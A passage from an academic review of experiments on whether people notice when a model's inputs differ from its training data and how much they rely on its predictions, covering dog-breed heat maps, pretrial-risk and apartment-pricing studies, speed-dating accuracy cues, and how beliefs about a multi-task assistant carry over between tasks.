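*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could tell that something was wrong with an image classifier. The 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells such models. More than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning, so the study is weak evidence about laypeople, though laypeople would probably do no better.

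Participants first read a short guide to the ten dog breeds the model could recognise. They then saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's label for each and a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the label. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell and gave a reason. In one condition the model was sound, but the dogs belonged to breeds outside its ten. Participants declined to recommend the model, and they mainly cited the wrong labels rather than the heat maps.

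Participants were right to reject the model for these dogs, but the task made that easy. A classifier that can only answer with one of ten breeds will mislabel every dog of an eleventh, and anyone who knows dogs can see that a greyhound is not a pug. An estate agent cannot tell just by looking at a mansion that $1.8 million is the wrong price. The researchers also asked only whether the model was ready to sell, so a participant could reject it without realising that the breeds were missing from its training data.

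In the same study, the researchers trained another model on photographs in which each breed always had its own background, such as a highway for pugs. They tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds, where a model that had learned the backgrounds would still get the breed right, so participants had less warning from the labels. Most participants said that the heat map did not highlight what they had expected, but they rejected this model less firmly than the other flawed models. Their median ratings for three types of heat map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model on familiar breeds and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on scrambled labels. With the third type, the sound model and the one that had learned the backgrounds received the same median rating.

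Heat maps may look normal even when a model's inputs are very different from its training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits and compared its heat maps with those of a model trained on clothing. For a standard type of map, the visual similarity was 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the two models' rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001). Someone checking the first model's maps by eye could easily have thought they were normal.

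Users outside the laboratory also respond to visible mistakes. Lai and colleagues set up a model to report toxic comments to the moderators of a Reddit community. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments, a decision that required no knowledge of the training data.

In their main experiment, Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowd workers to search comments by keyword and choose keywords that marked comments on which a toxicity model could be trusted. The system then acted on the model's predictions only for comments containing one of those keywords. This raised precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, above that of the model alone, even when the model had been trained on data from elsewhere. With that model, however, the combination did no better than keyword rules alone. Some of the gain may have come from the keywords themselves,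 since a comment containing a well-chosen insult is often toxic whatever the model predicts. The experiment measures how well people can find where a model works, but they might do this without noticing that the comments differ from its training data.

A model's mistakes are a useful cue only for people who trust their own judgement of the case. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a participant who started to call a heartbeat abnormal but changed her mind when she saw the model's label, which was wrongly "normal". The researchers also laid example signals over the heartbeat as another cue, and all the participants said that they gave the model's prediction less weight when those signals varied a lot. These are self-reports and don't measure how much the participants' decisions changed.

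### Hits and false alarms

Suppose researchers show participants a run of family houses and then a run of slightly larger ones, and 60 per cent say that the houses changed. That figure means little until other participants, whose houses did not change, answer the same question. If 50 per cent of them also say yes, most of the apparent noticing is guesswork. If only 10 per cent do, the participants can see the difference fairly well. The d′ of the previous section puts both rates into one number:

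d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of people who report a change when there was one, the false-alarm rate is the share who report one when there was none, and z is the inverse of Φ. If the hit rate is 60 per cent, d′ is 0.25 when the false-alarm rate is 50 per cent and 1.53 when it is 10 per cent.

Counting hits alone can make a useless warning look effective. Suppose a warning that "the houses may differ from earlier ones" raises hits from 40 to 70 per cent and false alarms from 10 to 31 per cent. The d′ stays at about 1.0, so people have become more willing to say yes but no better at telling changed houses from unchanged ones.

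This measure also allows a fair comparison with the best possible, or ideal, observer. For ten houses whose floor areas have shifted by half a standard deviation, the ideal observer's d′ was 1.58. This d′ grows with the square root of the number of houses, so if participants reach 0.79, half the ideal, they do as well as an ideal observer who saw only a quarter of the houses, or two or three of the ten.

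The drawback of asking each participant only once is that the study needs many people. It needs about 385 in each group, or 770 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 60 per cent hit rate from a 50 per cent false-alarm rate. That total is more than twice the average for the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Researchers could instead give each person many short runs of houses, as in the urn experiments, but participants would know what to look for after the first question.

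### Ratings of similarity

Yes-or-no answers do not show how different the new cases seem. For that, researchers can ask people to rate each case's similarity to the earlier ones, say from 1 to 7, and compare the ratings with a distance that a program computes. Much then depends on the choice of distance. Suppose floor area and number of bedrooms have a correlation of 0.8 among the old houses. A large family house is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both. A converted warehouse is 1.5 above average in area and 1.5 below in bedrooms. Measured in a straight line, both are 2.1 standard deviations from the average house. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

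√((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²))

where a and b are the two deviations from the average and ρ is the correlation. It gives 1.6 for the family house and 4.7 for the warehouse. A participant who rates the two as equally familiar agrees exactly with the straight-line distance and has missed the point according to the other. The Mahalanobis distance is the better standard here, because the old records contain plenty of houses like the first and hardly any like the second. Researchers should settle the choice before they see any ratings, or they can pick whichever distance makes people look more perceptive.

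People also use rating scales differently. One person may rate every case two points lower than another without noticing any more change, so it is safer to calculate the correlation between ratings and distances separately for each person.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) compared people's choices with a program's score for dataset shift. Participants first used images, sound recordings and motion data together with the score, then picked out the high-scoring inputs themselves. The researchers measured success with the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs in both the participant's selection and the correct one, divided by the number in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound and 0.64 for motion.

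If 10 of 20 inputs have high scores and a participant picks 10, an index of 0.75 means that eight or nine of the picks are right. Random picking would give an index of about 0.33. The researchers suggest that people learned most from the images because they understood them best. If so, laypeople should find it hardest to judge similarity in data that only a specialist can read. However, these participants had just practised with the score, so the result shows that people can learn to judge similarity, but not whether they would notice differences unaided.

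### Questions that prompt the noticing

Asking an agent whether these houses are like the earlier ones will make her look for differences that she would otherwise have ignored. Likewise, some of Forsgren and colleagues' participants tracked a proportion much better after a warning that it could change. Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have been unusually alert to faults because they were playing quality testers. Kalananthan and colleagues removed the original workflow's suggestions to participants to avoid influencing them.

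Researchers can measure how a question about similarity affects people's behaviour by asking it of only half the participants and comparing how often each half follows the model. If those who are asked follow the model on 55 per cent of mansions and the others on 70 per cent, the question has changed people's behaviour, and the answers to it are a poor guide to what the others noticed.

Asking everyone at the end avoids this problem but creates others. People may have forgotten the early cases by then. Some who overruled the model may say that the houses looked strange to make their decision sound reasonable, and others, like the participant who changed her mind about the heartbeat, may have come to see the case as the model did. To reduce these problems, researchers can ask an open question, such as "Did anything about the houses change?", before asking about particular features. If they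 include some features that stayed the same, such as the heating system, they can also calculate a false-alarm rate.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a study does all this and finds that people who rate the new houses as less similar also follow the model less. Noticing the difference may have made them more careful, but disagreement with the model could produce the same pattern. Lu and Yin found that people rely less on a model that contradicts judgements they feel confident about. If the model keeps contradicting them, they might also decide that the new houses differ from its training data.

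Suppose a study has 200 participants. The model seldom contradicts 100 of them, and 80 of these rate the new houses as similar to the old. It often contradicts the other 100, and 20 of these rate the houses as similar. Participants in the first group follow the model 80 per cent of the time and those in the second 40 per cent, whether or not they see a difference in the houses. Yet if we pool the groups, those who rate the houses as similar follow the model 72 per cent of the time and the rest 48 per cent. This 24-point gap comes entirely from how often the model contradicts the participants.

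Researchers could remove this problem by comparing people whom the model contradicted equally often, but other factors would still affect both perceived similarity and reliance. For example, an experienced agent may see more differences between houses and also trust her own valuations more. Reliance could also affect perceived similarity, since someone who accepts every estimate has little reason to look closely at the houses.

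A better test would randomly vary how similar the new houses seem to the training data, while giving everyone the same new houses and estimates. For example, researchers could draw real examples from a varied set of training data and show half the participants those most like the new houses and the other half those least like them. If the second group followed the model less, disagreement and experience could not explain the difference, because participants were assigned at random. Researchers would still have to ask each person how many of the next 20 estimates they expected to be right. Otherwise, they could not tell whether people who kept following the model had missed the difference between the houses and the examples, or had noticed it and expected the model to still be accurate.

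## Experiments that change the cases and record how far people follow the model

Most researchers have used a simpler design, in which they give people some cases that resemble the model's training data and some that don't, and compare how closely people follow the model on each. If people follow it less on the unfamiliar cases, they may have noticed the difference, but their answers can also move away from the model's for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

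### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues used three datasets in their 2021 experiment. ICPSR covers 40,551 defendants arrested in the United States between 1990 and 2009, and the task is to predict whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss a court date. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. In both, the model and the participants are given seven facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal record. BIOS contains 205,360 online biographies, and the task is to say whether the person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

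To create a shift, the researchers trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies became the out-of-distribution cases. The researchers chose these cut-offs to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible, so the shifts may be more harmful than typical ones.

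Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, in six groups of 216. Everyone judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. Three groups saw the model's prediction for each case, with colours marking the features that counted for or against it. The other three groups saw no predictions for these cases. Two of them had practised on five or six examples with the model's help, and the third never saw the model.

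| Task | Model's accuracy, familiar and new cases | Accuracy of people who never saw the model, familiar and new cases | Agreement with the model on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 68.4%, 55.0% | 60.9%, 55.9% | About 10 points lower |
| COMPAS | 65.5%, 56.1% | 60.0%, 54.5% | About 10 points lower |
| BIOS | 84.1%, 76.6% | 63.5%, 68.4% | Slightly higher (under 4 points) |

The fall in agreement was statistically significant in all six groups for ICPSR and in four of the six for COMPAS. The rise for BIOS was significant in only one group.

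Liu and colleagues also separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. For ICPSR, all six groups agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young, and all but the group that never saw the model also agreed with right predictions less often. For COMPAS, agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in three groups, and agreement with right ones did not change reliably. For BIOS, five groups agreed with right predictions more often when the biography was short, and agreement with wrong predictions did not differ significantly in five groups.

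The researchers suggest that people seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants. This is hard to accept because the groups that saw no predictions also gave answers that matched the model's less often, and they can't have lost faith in a model they had never seen.

A likely reason is that people and the model judged older defendants by similar rules of thumb. Suppose a person is right with probability h and the model with probability a. For a yes-or-no question, if their errors are unrelated,

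agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

With the ICPSR accuracies in the table, this gives 54 per cent for older defendants and 51 per cent for younger ones, a gap of about 3 points instead of 10, so the errors must have been related. People tended to agree with the model's wrong predictions about older defendants at least as often as with its right ones, which happens when both make the same mistakes.

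So people can agree with the model less without relying on it less. The estate agent, for example, agreed with the model less on the mansions, but her switch fraction stayed at 25 per cent. Measuring reliance here requires comparing people who saw the predictions with people who didn't.

People followed wrong predictions about cases unlike the training data. When the ICPSR model was wrong about young defendants, all three groups that saw its predictions agreed with it significantly more often than the group that never saw the model. The same was true of short biographies. For COMPAS, agreement fell significantly in all three groups that saw no predictions but in only one of the three that saw them. This might mean that people relied on the model slightly more for young defendants, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish a difference between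 the groups.

One group could also change a defendant's age or criminal record on the screen and see how the prediction changed, which could have shown them that the model handled youth badly. But people in this group agreed with wrong predictions no less often than people who saw fixed explanations, and for ICPSR their average agreement with wrong predictions was the highest of any group.

The biography results have a similar explanation to the defendant results. People who never saw the model did better on short biographies than on long ones, and people who are right more often will agree more often with a model's right predictions. This increase had to outweigh a small decrease caused by the model's lower accuracy. If people had agreed with 75 per cent of right predictions and 55 per cent of wrong ones throughout, the lower accuracy alone would have cut overall agreement from about 72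 to 70 per cent.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Nothing about a 23-year-old defendant looks strange, and participants who had seen a handful of examples had little reason to suspect that the model had never met one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used cases that anyone might find odd, such as an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, who priced apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. The simpler version of the model was

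price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This rule explained 82 per cent of the variation in sale prices, but it goes badly wrong when a small apartment has many bathrooms.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more without feedback. One group had no model, and the other four had models of nearly equal accuracy. These models were presented as using either two features or eight, with their weights either visible or hidden. For each apartment, people in these four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

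The last two apartments were the unusual ones. One was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million (83 per cent too high) and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million (69 per cent too high). The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million. It has no true price, but the formula gives $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom, so about $700,000 of the estimate is for the two extra bathrooms.

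(Strictly, two such apartments are outliers and not a distribution shift.)

On the ordinary apartments, people with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one. They would have done even better by copying the model. On the real unusual apartment, people with a model corrected its price enough to do better than the model, but seeing that price still made them less accurate than people without a model.

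For the three-bathroom apartment, the four groups with a model gave average prices ranging from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected visible weights to help people catch the mistakes. A second experiment, with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

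Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons. People who see a table of weights have more to read and may overlook the strange number of bathrooms. They can also work out the model's inflated price, and their guess of that price was still on the screen when they gave their own. People who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower.

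In the third experiment, 999 people priced all twelve apartments before seeing the model and then revised their prices. Seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This fits both proposed reasons, because participants had already looked carefully at each apartment and the figure on the screen was now their own estimate.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the reasons separately. Participants didn't guess the model's prediction, so a guess couldn't influence their final price. Half of them saw a message that flagged the unusual apartments as possible outliers. One was the three-bathroom apartment from before, and the other was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows the average price people gave.

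| Apartment | Model's price | Visible weights, no message | Hidden weights, no message | Visible weights, message | Hidden weights, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the message, people who saw the weights still corrected less than people who didn't, so their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant for either apartment. This supports the idea that people had overlooked the strange features, although the researchers did not record what anyone looked at. The message may also have worked partly because people took it as a hint that the price was wrong.

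Even people who saw the message took only about $230,000 off the price of the larger apartment. Nobody can say exactly how much they should have taken off, because extra bathrooms add some value, but $1.27 million still looks expensive for a one-bedroom apartment compared with the $649,000 sale. The message also appeared only on unusual apartments, so the experiment can't show whether people would have abandoned a good estimate if the message had appeared on an ordinary one.

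### What people go by when no error is visible

A prediction that two people will want a second date, or that a defendant will miss a court hearing, rarely looks absurd, so people need another basis for deciding how far to follow the model. Its stated accuracy is an obvious one. In the 2019 speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, 1,994 people judged 40 dates. All saw the same predictions, but some were told that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large data set, while others were told nothing about its accuracy.

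People who were told the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate followed it more than people who were told 60 or 70 per cent or were given no figure. After 20 dates, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80 per cent of them. Stated accuracy still made a difference after this feedback, but it accounted for 1.4 per cent of the variation in people's switch fractions, down from 6.1 per cent before. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

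In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates. After people learned that it had been right on only 55 per cent, a stated accuracy of 90 rather than 60 per cent no longer made a significant difference. Bad results can therefore largely override a high stated accuracy, but only once people have seen them. When new cases start to differ from the training data, an estate agent may wait months for results, while the model's brochure still gives the old accuracy.

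A model's past accuracy can also be a poor guide to its current accuracy. In a third experiment, 1,042 people each saw the model get 55, 80 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates right. For the next 20 dates, they all saw the same predictions, 80 per cent of which were right. Nobody told the people who had seen 100 per cent accuracy that it had fallen. People who had seen higher accuracy in the first 20 dates followed the later predictions more.

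People who haven't been told a model's accuracy or seen any results can still compare its answers with their own judgement. Lu and Yin tested this with 20 dates about which people usually felt sure. Most people's confident answer was right on 14 of them and wrong on 6. One version of the model gave the majority's answer on all 20. Another agreed with the majority on only 8 but was right on all 6 dates that most people got wrong, so both versions were right on 14. A third version's level of agreement fell between theirs.

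The 301 participants received no feedback. They then judged ten dates about which people usually felt unsure, and everyone saw the same predictions. Those whose model had agreed with them the most switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed the least, by about half a standard deviation. They also ended up agreeing more often with its wrong predictions, and they considered the model, which had repeated their mistakes, more accurate and more competent.

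When Lu and Yin told another 466 people that the model had been right on 50 or 80 per cent of the first 20 dates, earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on reliance. In a third experiment, again without feedback, they varied how sure people felt when the model agreed or disagreed with them. Among people who had mostly felt sure when the model agreed with them, disagreements reduced reliance more when they felt sure about the date than when they felt unsure. Among people who had mostly felt unsure when it agreed, how sure they felt when it disagreed made no significant difference.

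### How agreement can hide a shift

Suppose an estate agent and a computer program each predict whether houses will sell above their asking prices. The agent judges the program by how often it agrees with her on the houses she feels sure about. The table shows 100 family houses and 100 mansions that she feels sure about, with two possible outcomes for the mansions.

| | Family houses | Mansions, first outcome | Mansions, second outcome |
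|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 45 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 35 | 45 |
| Only the program right | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the agent right | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| **Agreement** | **80** | **80** | **90** |
| **Program right** | **90** | **50** | **50** |

The program's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent in both outcomes. In the first, the program agrees with the agent as often as before, so she has no reason to change how much she relies on it. In the second, it agrees with her more often, and she relies on it more. This could happen if she and the program both expect large houses on good streets to sell above the asking price, but buyers of these houses bargain hard.

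Agreement can also rise because she feels sure less often. Suppose she feels sure about only 5 of the next 20 mansions, and the program agrees with her on all 5 but on only 5 of the other 15. The program has contradicted her on half the mansions, but she judges it only by the 5 she felt sure about, and it agreed with her on all of those.

The rule works much better if her errors are unrelated to the program's. By the earlier formula for agreement, when the program's accuracy falls, agreement falls by (2h − 1) times as much, where h is her own accuracy. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, a 40-point fall in the program's accuracy lowers agreement by 24 points, which she may well notice. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, the same fall lowers agreement by only 4 points. People who never saw the model judged 56 per cent of the young ICPSR defendants correctly, so they would have learned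 very little from their disagreements with it, even if they had paid close attention to them.

### Why the results point in different directions

Agreement with the model fell for young defendants and rose slightly for short biographies, while Chiang and Yin's participants relied more on their model out-of-distribution. The first two results don't fit the explanation that people rely more on a model when a task gets harder. People working alone were less accurate on the young defendants, where agreement fell, and more accurate on the short biographies, where it rose. Difficulty still affects these results by changing the answers people would have given without the model.

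For the biographies, Liu and colleagues suggest instead that short texts leave people unsure, so they turn to the model. This is possible even though unaided accuracy rose, since people can be right without feeling sure. There is little evidence for it, however. In a pilot study, 15 students felt more confident about professions than about defendants, but this compares two tasks rather than long and short biographies. Turning to the model also can't explain why people who never saw it agreed more often with its correct predictions. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are about each case before showing them the prediction.

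Agreement about young defendants fell even in groups that saw no predictions, so odd-looking predictions can't explain that drop. They could explain much of what happened with the apartments, where every strange layout came with an inflated price. People may have reacted to the three bathrooms, or they may just have thought that $1.5 million was too much for one bedroom. They lowered their prices further when the outlier message drew attention to the apartment, which suggests that the layout mattered. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need strange apartments with sensible prices and ordinary apartments with inflated ones.

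Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measured reliance. Liu and colleagues did not collect a first answer before showing the prediction, so they could measure whether people agreed with the model but not whether they switched to its answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had the same problem in three of their four experiments, where they measured reliance only by how far people's estimates were from the model's price. Suppose two people both value the three-bathroom apartment at $1.3 million after seeing the model's $1.5 million. One thought $1.3 million from the start and ignored the model. The other began at $700,000 and moved three quarters of the way towards the model's price. Both end up $200,000 below the model, although only the second relied on it.

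These measurement problems can explain most of the fall in agreement about defendants and the small rise for biographies, without any change in reliance. They may not explain Chiang and Yin's result. Liu and colleagues describe the participants in that study as aware of the shift, whereas they could only infer awareness from their own participants' answers. If that description is right, people can know that the cases have changed and still rely on the model more.

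## Experiments on how a belief about a model carries from one task to the next

Each model in those experiments did one job, so users knew roughly what kind of case it was for. Users of a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, have much less information about this. An estate agent might use the same assistant to write listings, explain leases and estimate the cost of a new roof. She cannot inspect its training text to tell whether a question about roofs is in-distribution, so she has to guess from how the assistant did on other tasks.

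A layperson will certainly notice that a task about a roof differs from one about a lease. Experiments in which one model does several tasks therefore mainly test whether people infer that its accuracy may differ from task to task, and whether they act on that inference.

### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 adults in the United States use a simulated assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right on 30 per cent of the sentences, 60 per cent of the trips and 90 per cent of the pictures. Each participant did all three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each.

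Before each task, participants estimated the percentage chance that the assistant would get the next answer right. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and gave a new estimate.

People who ended one task with a belief about the assistant's accuracy that was 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Among people with the same previous belief, average starting beliefs for trips and pictures were within 3 points of those for grammar, and neither difference was statistically significant. Participants had done a tutorial on each task and could see how different the tasks were. On average, they still did not expect the assistant to be much better at one task than at another, though its true accuracy differed by up to 60 points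 between tasks.

The figure of 3 to 4 points probably overstates how much people carried over, because some people trust machines more than others do. In the same study, each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Two people who differed by two points on that scale would start every task about 17 points apart, even if neither carried anything over. Biswas and colleagues found the same result after adjusting for participants' knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking, but did not adjust for trust. When they compared participants only with themselves, an ending belief 10 points higher predicted a starting belief just 0.4 points higher, which they could not distinguish from zero.

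That comparison probably errs in the other direction, because it uses only two starting beliefs per person, for the second and third tasks. If someone happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief, she will probably end it with a high belief too, and then start the third at her normal level. Her ending beliefs have gone up while her starting beliefs have gone down, which hides any carry-over.

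The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. For each extra percentage point of accuracy in the previous task, people started the next one with a belief 0.088 points higher. Doing the picture task just before, instead of the sentence task, therefore raised the starting belief by about 5 points. A trusting temperament cannot explain this, because the task order was random. By the third task everyone had done both of the others, so the figure may understate the effect of a single earlier task. People seem to carry beliefs over, but the effect was small compared with the 60-point difference in accuracy that produced it.

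### From belief to delegation

Participants let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they felt sure of themselves. Biswas and colleagues report in their results tables and abstract that self-confidence predicted delegation even after they controlled for belief in the assistant's accuracy, but they write in their introduction that it did not. With the other factor held constant, a 10-point rise in belief would raise a 50 per cent chance of delegating to about 55 per cent, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence would lower it to about 46 per cent.

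Self-confidence had no significant effect in the first round of each task, before any feedback. But that estimate is so uncertain that the effect could have been as large as it was later.

On these figures, the 5-point difference in starting belief would raise a 50 per cent chance of delegating by only two or three points. An agent who moves from leases to roofs might well lose 40 points of self-confidence, which would raise that 50 per cent chance by about 15 points.

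### How far a belief should move

Once a task is under way, users can correct a bad starting belief, provided they see results. Suppose the agent thinks the assistant has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a roof, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten estimates, seven of them right. Statisticians write this as Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 7/10. She then sees ten real estimates, of which four are right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, adds the new counts to the old ones:

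Beta(7 + 4, 3 + 6) = Beta(11, 9), with a mean of 11/20 = 0.55

Her belief should fall by 0.15. If she updates at half the correct rate, it falls by 0.075 and stops at 0.625.

Biswas and colleagues found that people updated their beliefs at roughly half the correct rate. Their main estimate was 0.52, and other versions of the analysis gave 0.47 to 0.49. As in the experiments with urns, people mostly updated in the right direction but not far enough.

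People cannot keep adjusting only halfway indefinitely. If the assistant kept getting 40 per cent of its estimates right, the correct belief would approach 0.40, but someone who always moved only half the distance from 0.70 would never get below 0.55. The estimate covers ten rounds with a task, so it provides little evidence about what people believe after a year.

It also depends on how firm people's starting beliefs were. An agent who began with Beta(21, 9), which has the same mean but is as firm as 30 earlier estimates, and followed Bayes' rule exactly would end at 25/40, or 0.625. To measure firmness, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. These questions are hard, and many participants' answers failed the quality checks, so the main analysis used only 3,430 updates. Errors in the remaining answers would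 tend to make people look slower to update than they were.

### Whether a rational user starts afresh

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational. Their ideal user judges each task afresh, so her opinion of the assistant's grammar doesn't affect what she expects of its travel plans. This standard is right only if accuracy on one task is unrelated to accuracy on the other.

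Suppose the assistants that a user might have been given vary equally widely in accuracy on tasks A and B, and the correlation between the two is r. Her best estimate for B, before she sees any results on it, is then

average accuracy on B + r × (estimated accuracy on A − average accuracy on A)

If r is 0.3, a belief 10 points higher after the first task should raise a person's starting belief in the second by 3 points, which is about what the study found. Starting afresh is correct only if r is zero. Participants had some reason to expect a positive correlation, since developers usually improve a model at many things at once.

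In this experiment, the expectation would have misled participants. Each participant saw one task at each level of accuracy, so the assistant's accuracy on the other two tasks averaged 45 per cent after the 90 per cent task and 75 per cent after the 30 per cent task. A participant who knew this should have expected less of the assistant after it did well, but nobody told participants about the design and they could hardly have guessed it. To show that people carry over too much, researchers would have to compare how much they carry over with how closely real assistants' accuracy on one task is related to their accuracy on the others.

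### Errors on another crop

Carrying over a belief about a model from another task is harder to justify when people already have plenty of evidence about the current one. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 611 people, who played farmers and used sunshine, temperature and wind speed to predict how much water two invented crops needed. Participants got a useful rule for the easy crop, to ignore temperature and watch the wind, but had to work out a rule for the hard crop themselves.

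Participants saw 20 past rounds with the AI's prediction and error for each crop, then practised for ten more rounds with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted for pay, they chose separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's, without first seeing the AI's prediction.

For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it did so for one crop but made large systematic errors on the other. The researchers also varied the random part of the crops' water needs, which was either small and present in every round or large and present in about one round in five. The table shows how often participants delegated a crop for which the AI made the best possible predictions.

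| Crop and random variation | AI also accurate on the other crop | AI inaccurate on the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy, large and rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard, small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard, large and rare | 71% | 82% |

Both falls for the easy crop were statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.034 and 0.038). They also hurt participants' accuracy, because their own predictions for that crop were off by 8 or 9 units on average and the AI's by about 3. After 30 rounds of evidence about the AI's predictions for the easy crop, its record on the other crop should have made almost no difference.

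Where the random variation was large and rare, participants judged the AI's accuracy on the easy crop about the same whether or not it did badly on the hard one. They still delegated less when it did badly. They seem to have inferred correctly that its predictions for the easy crop were good, and then failed to act on this. (They gave these judgements in a questionnaire at the end, so their beliefs may have differed while they were choosing.)

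In contrast, people delegated the hard crop more often when the AI was bad at the easy one, 82 per cent of the time instead of 71. Erlei and colleagues did not expect this and have no firm explanation. The AI's good record on the hard crop may have stood out more beside a bad record on the easy one. These participants reported more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, although they found it less reliable overall. Errors on one task can therefore make people rely on a model either less or more on another.

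The two tasks were also very similar. Both used the same three measurements and had an amount of water as the answer, so some participants may have made one overall judgment of how good the AI was at irrigation. Erlei and colleagues suggest that carry-over may depend on how similar tasks seem to people, but they did not vary this similarity or ask participants about it.

### Expecting one general ability

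If people think that an AI's abilities rise and fall together, they will carry more of their belief about it from one task to the next. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested whether people expect an AI's abilities to be more closely linked than another person's in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). The 203 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched the other people's. Two thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

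Without feedback, people expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. With feedback, they adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, people who had seen the more accurate group of AIs and humans still rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

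Participants saw that the AI was better at some topics than at others. A statistical model that gave the AI a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But they thought these abilities were much more strongly correlated in the AI than in a person, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round with the less accurate AI, for example, people lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low.

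In the last round, people's estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average. By then they had seen its results on 36 questions in each topic, which would usually have been enough on their own to estimate its average score on a topic to within about one question in 12. People who relied on its overall performance instead were neglecting good evidence.

The participants' initial expectation was less unreasonable. Kelly and colleagues picked a language model for each topic separately, so the "AI system" could be several programs. A participant who expected a single program to be good at everything or bad at everything might have been more accurate about a real one. The experiment shows that people expect more uniform ability from an AI than from a person and correct this expectation too slowly, but it does not measure how uniform the abilities of real assistants are.

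### Generalising from one answer

A task such as "mathematics" covers a huge range of questions, and people may not expect the same accuracy on all of them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore studied the same inference one question at a time. They define the human generalization function as

b(x | x′, f)

which is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after she has seen its answer to another question, x′. For example, x′ might be a question about service charges in a lease and x one about who repairs the roof.

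They collected 18,972 examples from people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test sets for language models, on subjects from law and chemistry to puzzles. In each example, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer x correctly. The participant then saw how it had answered x′ and could change the estimate.

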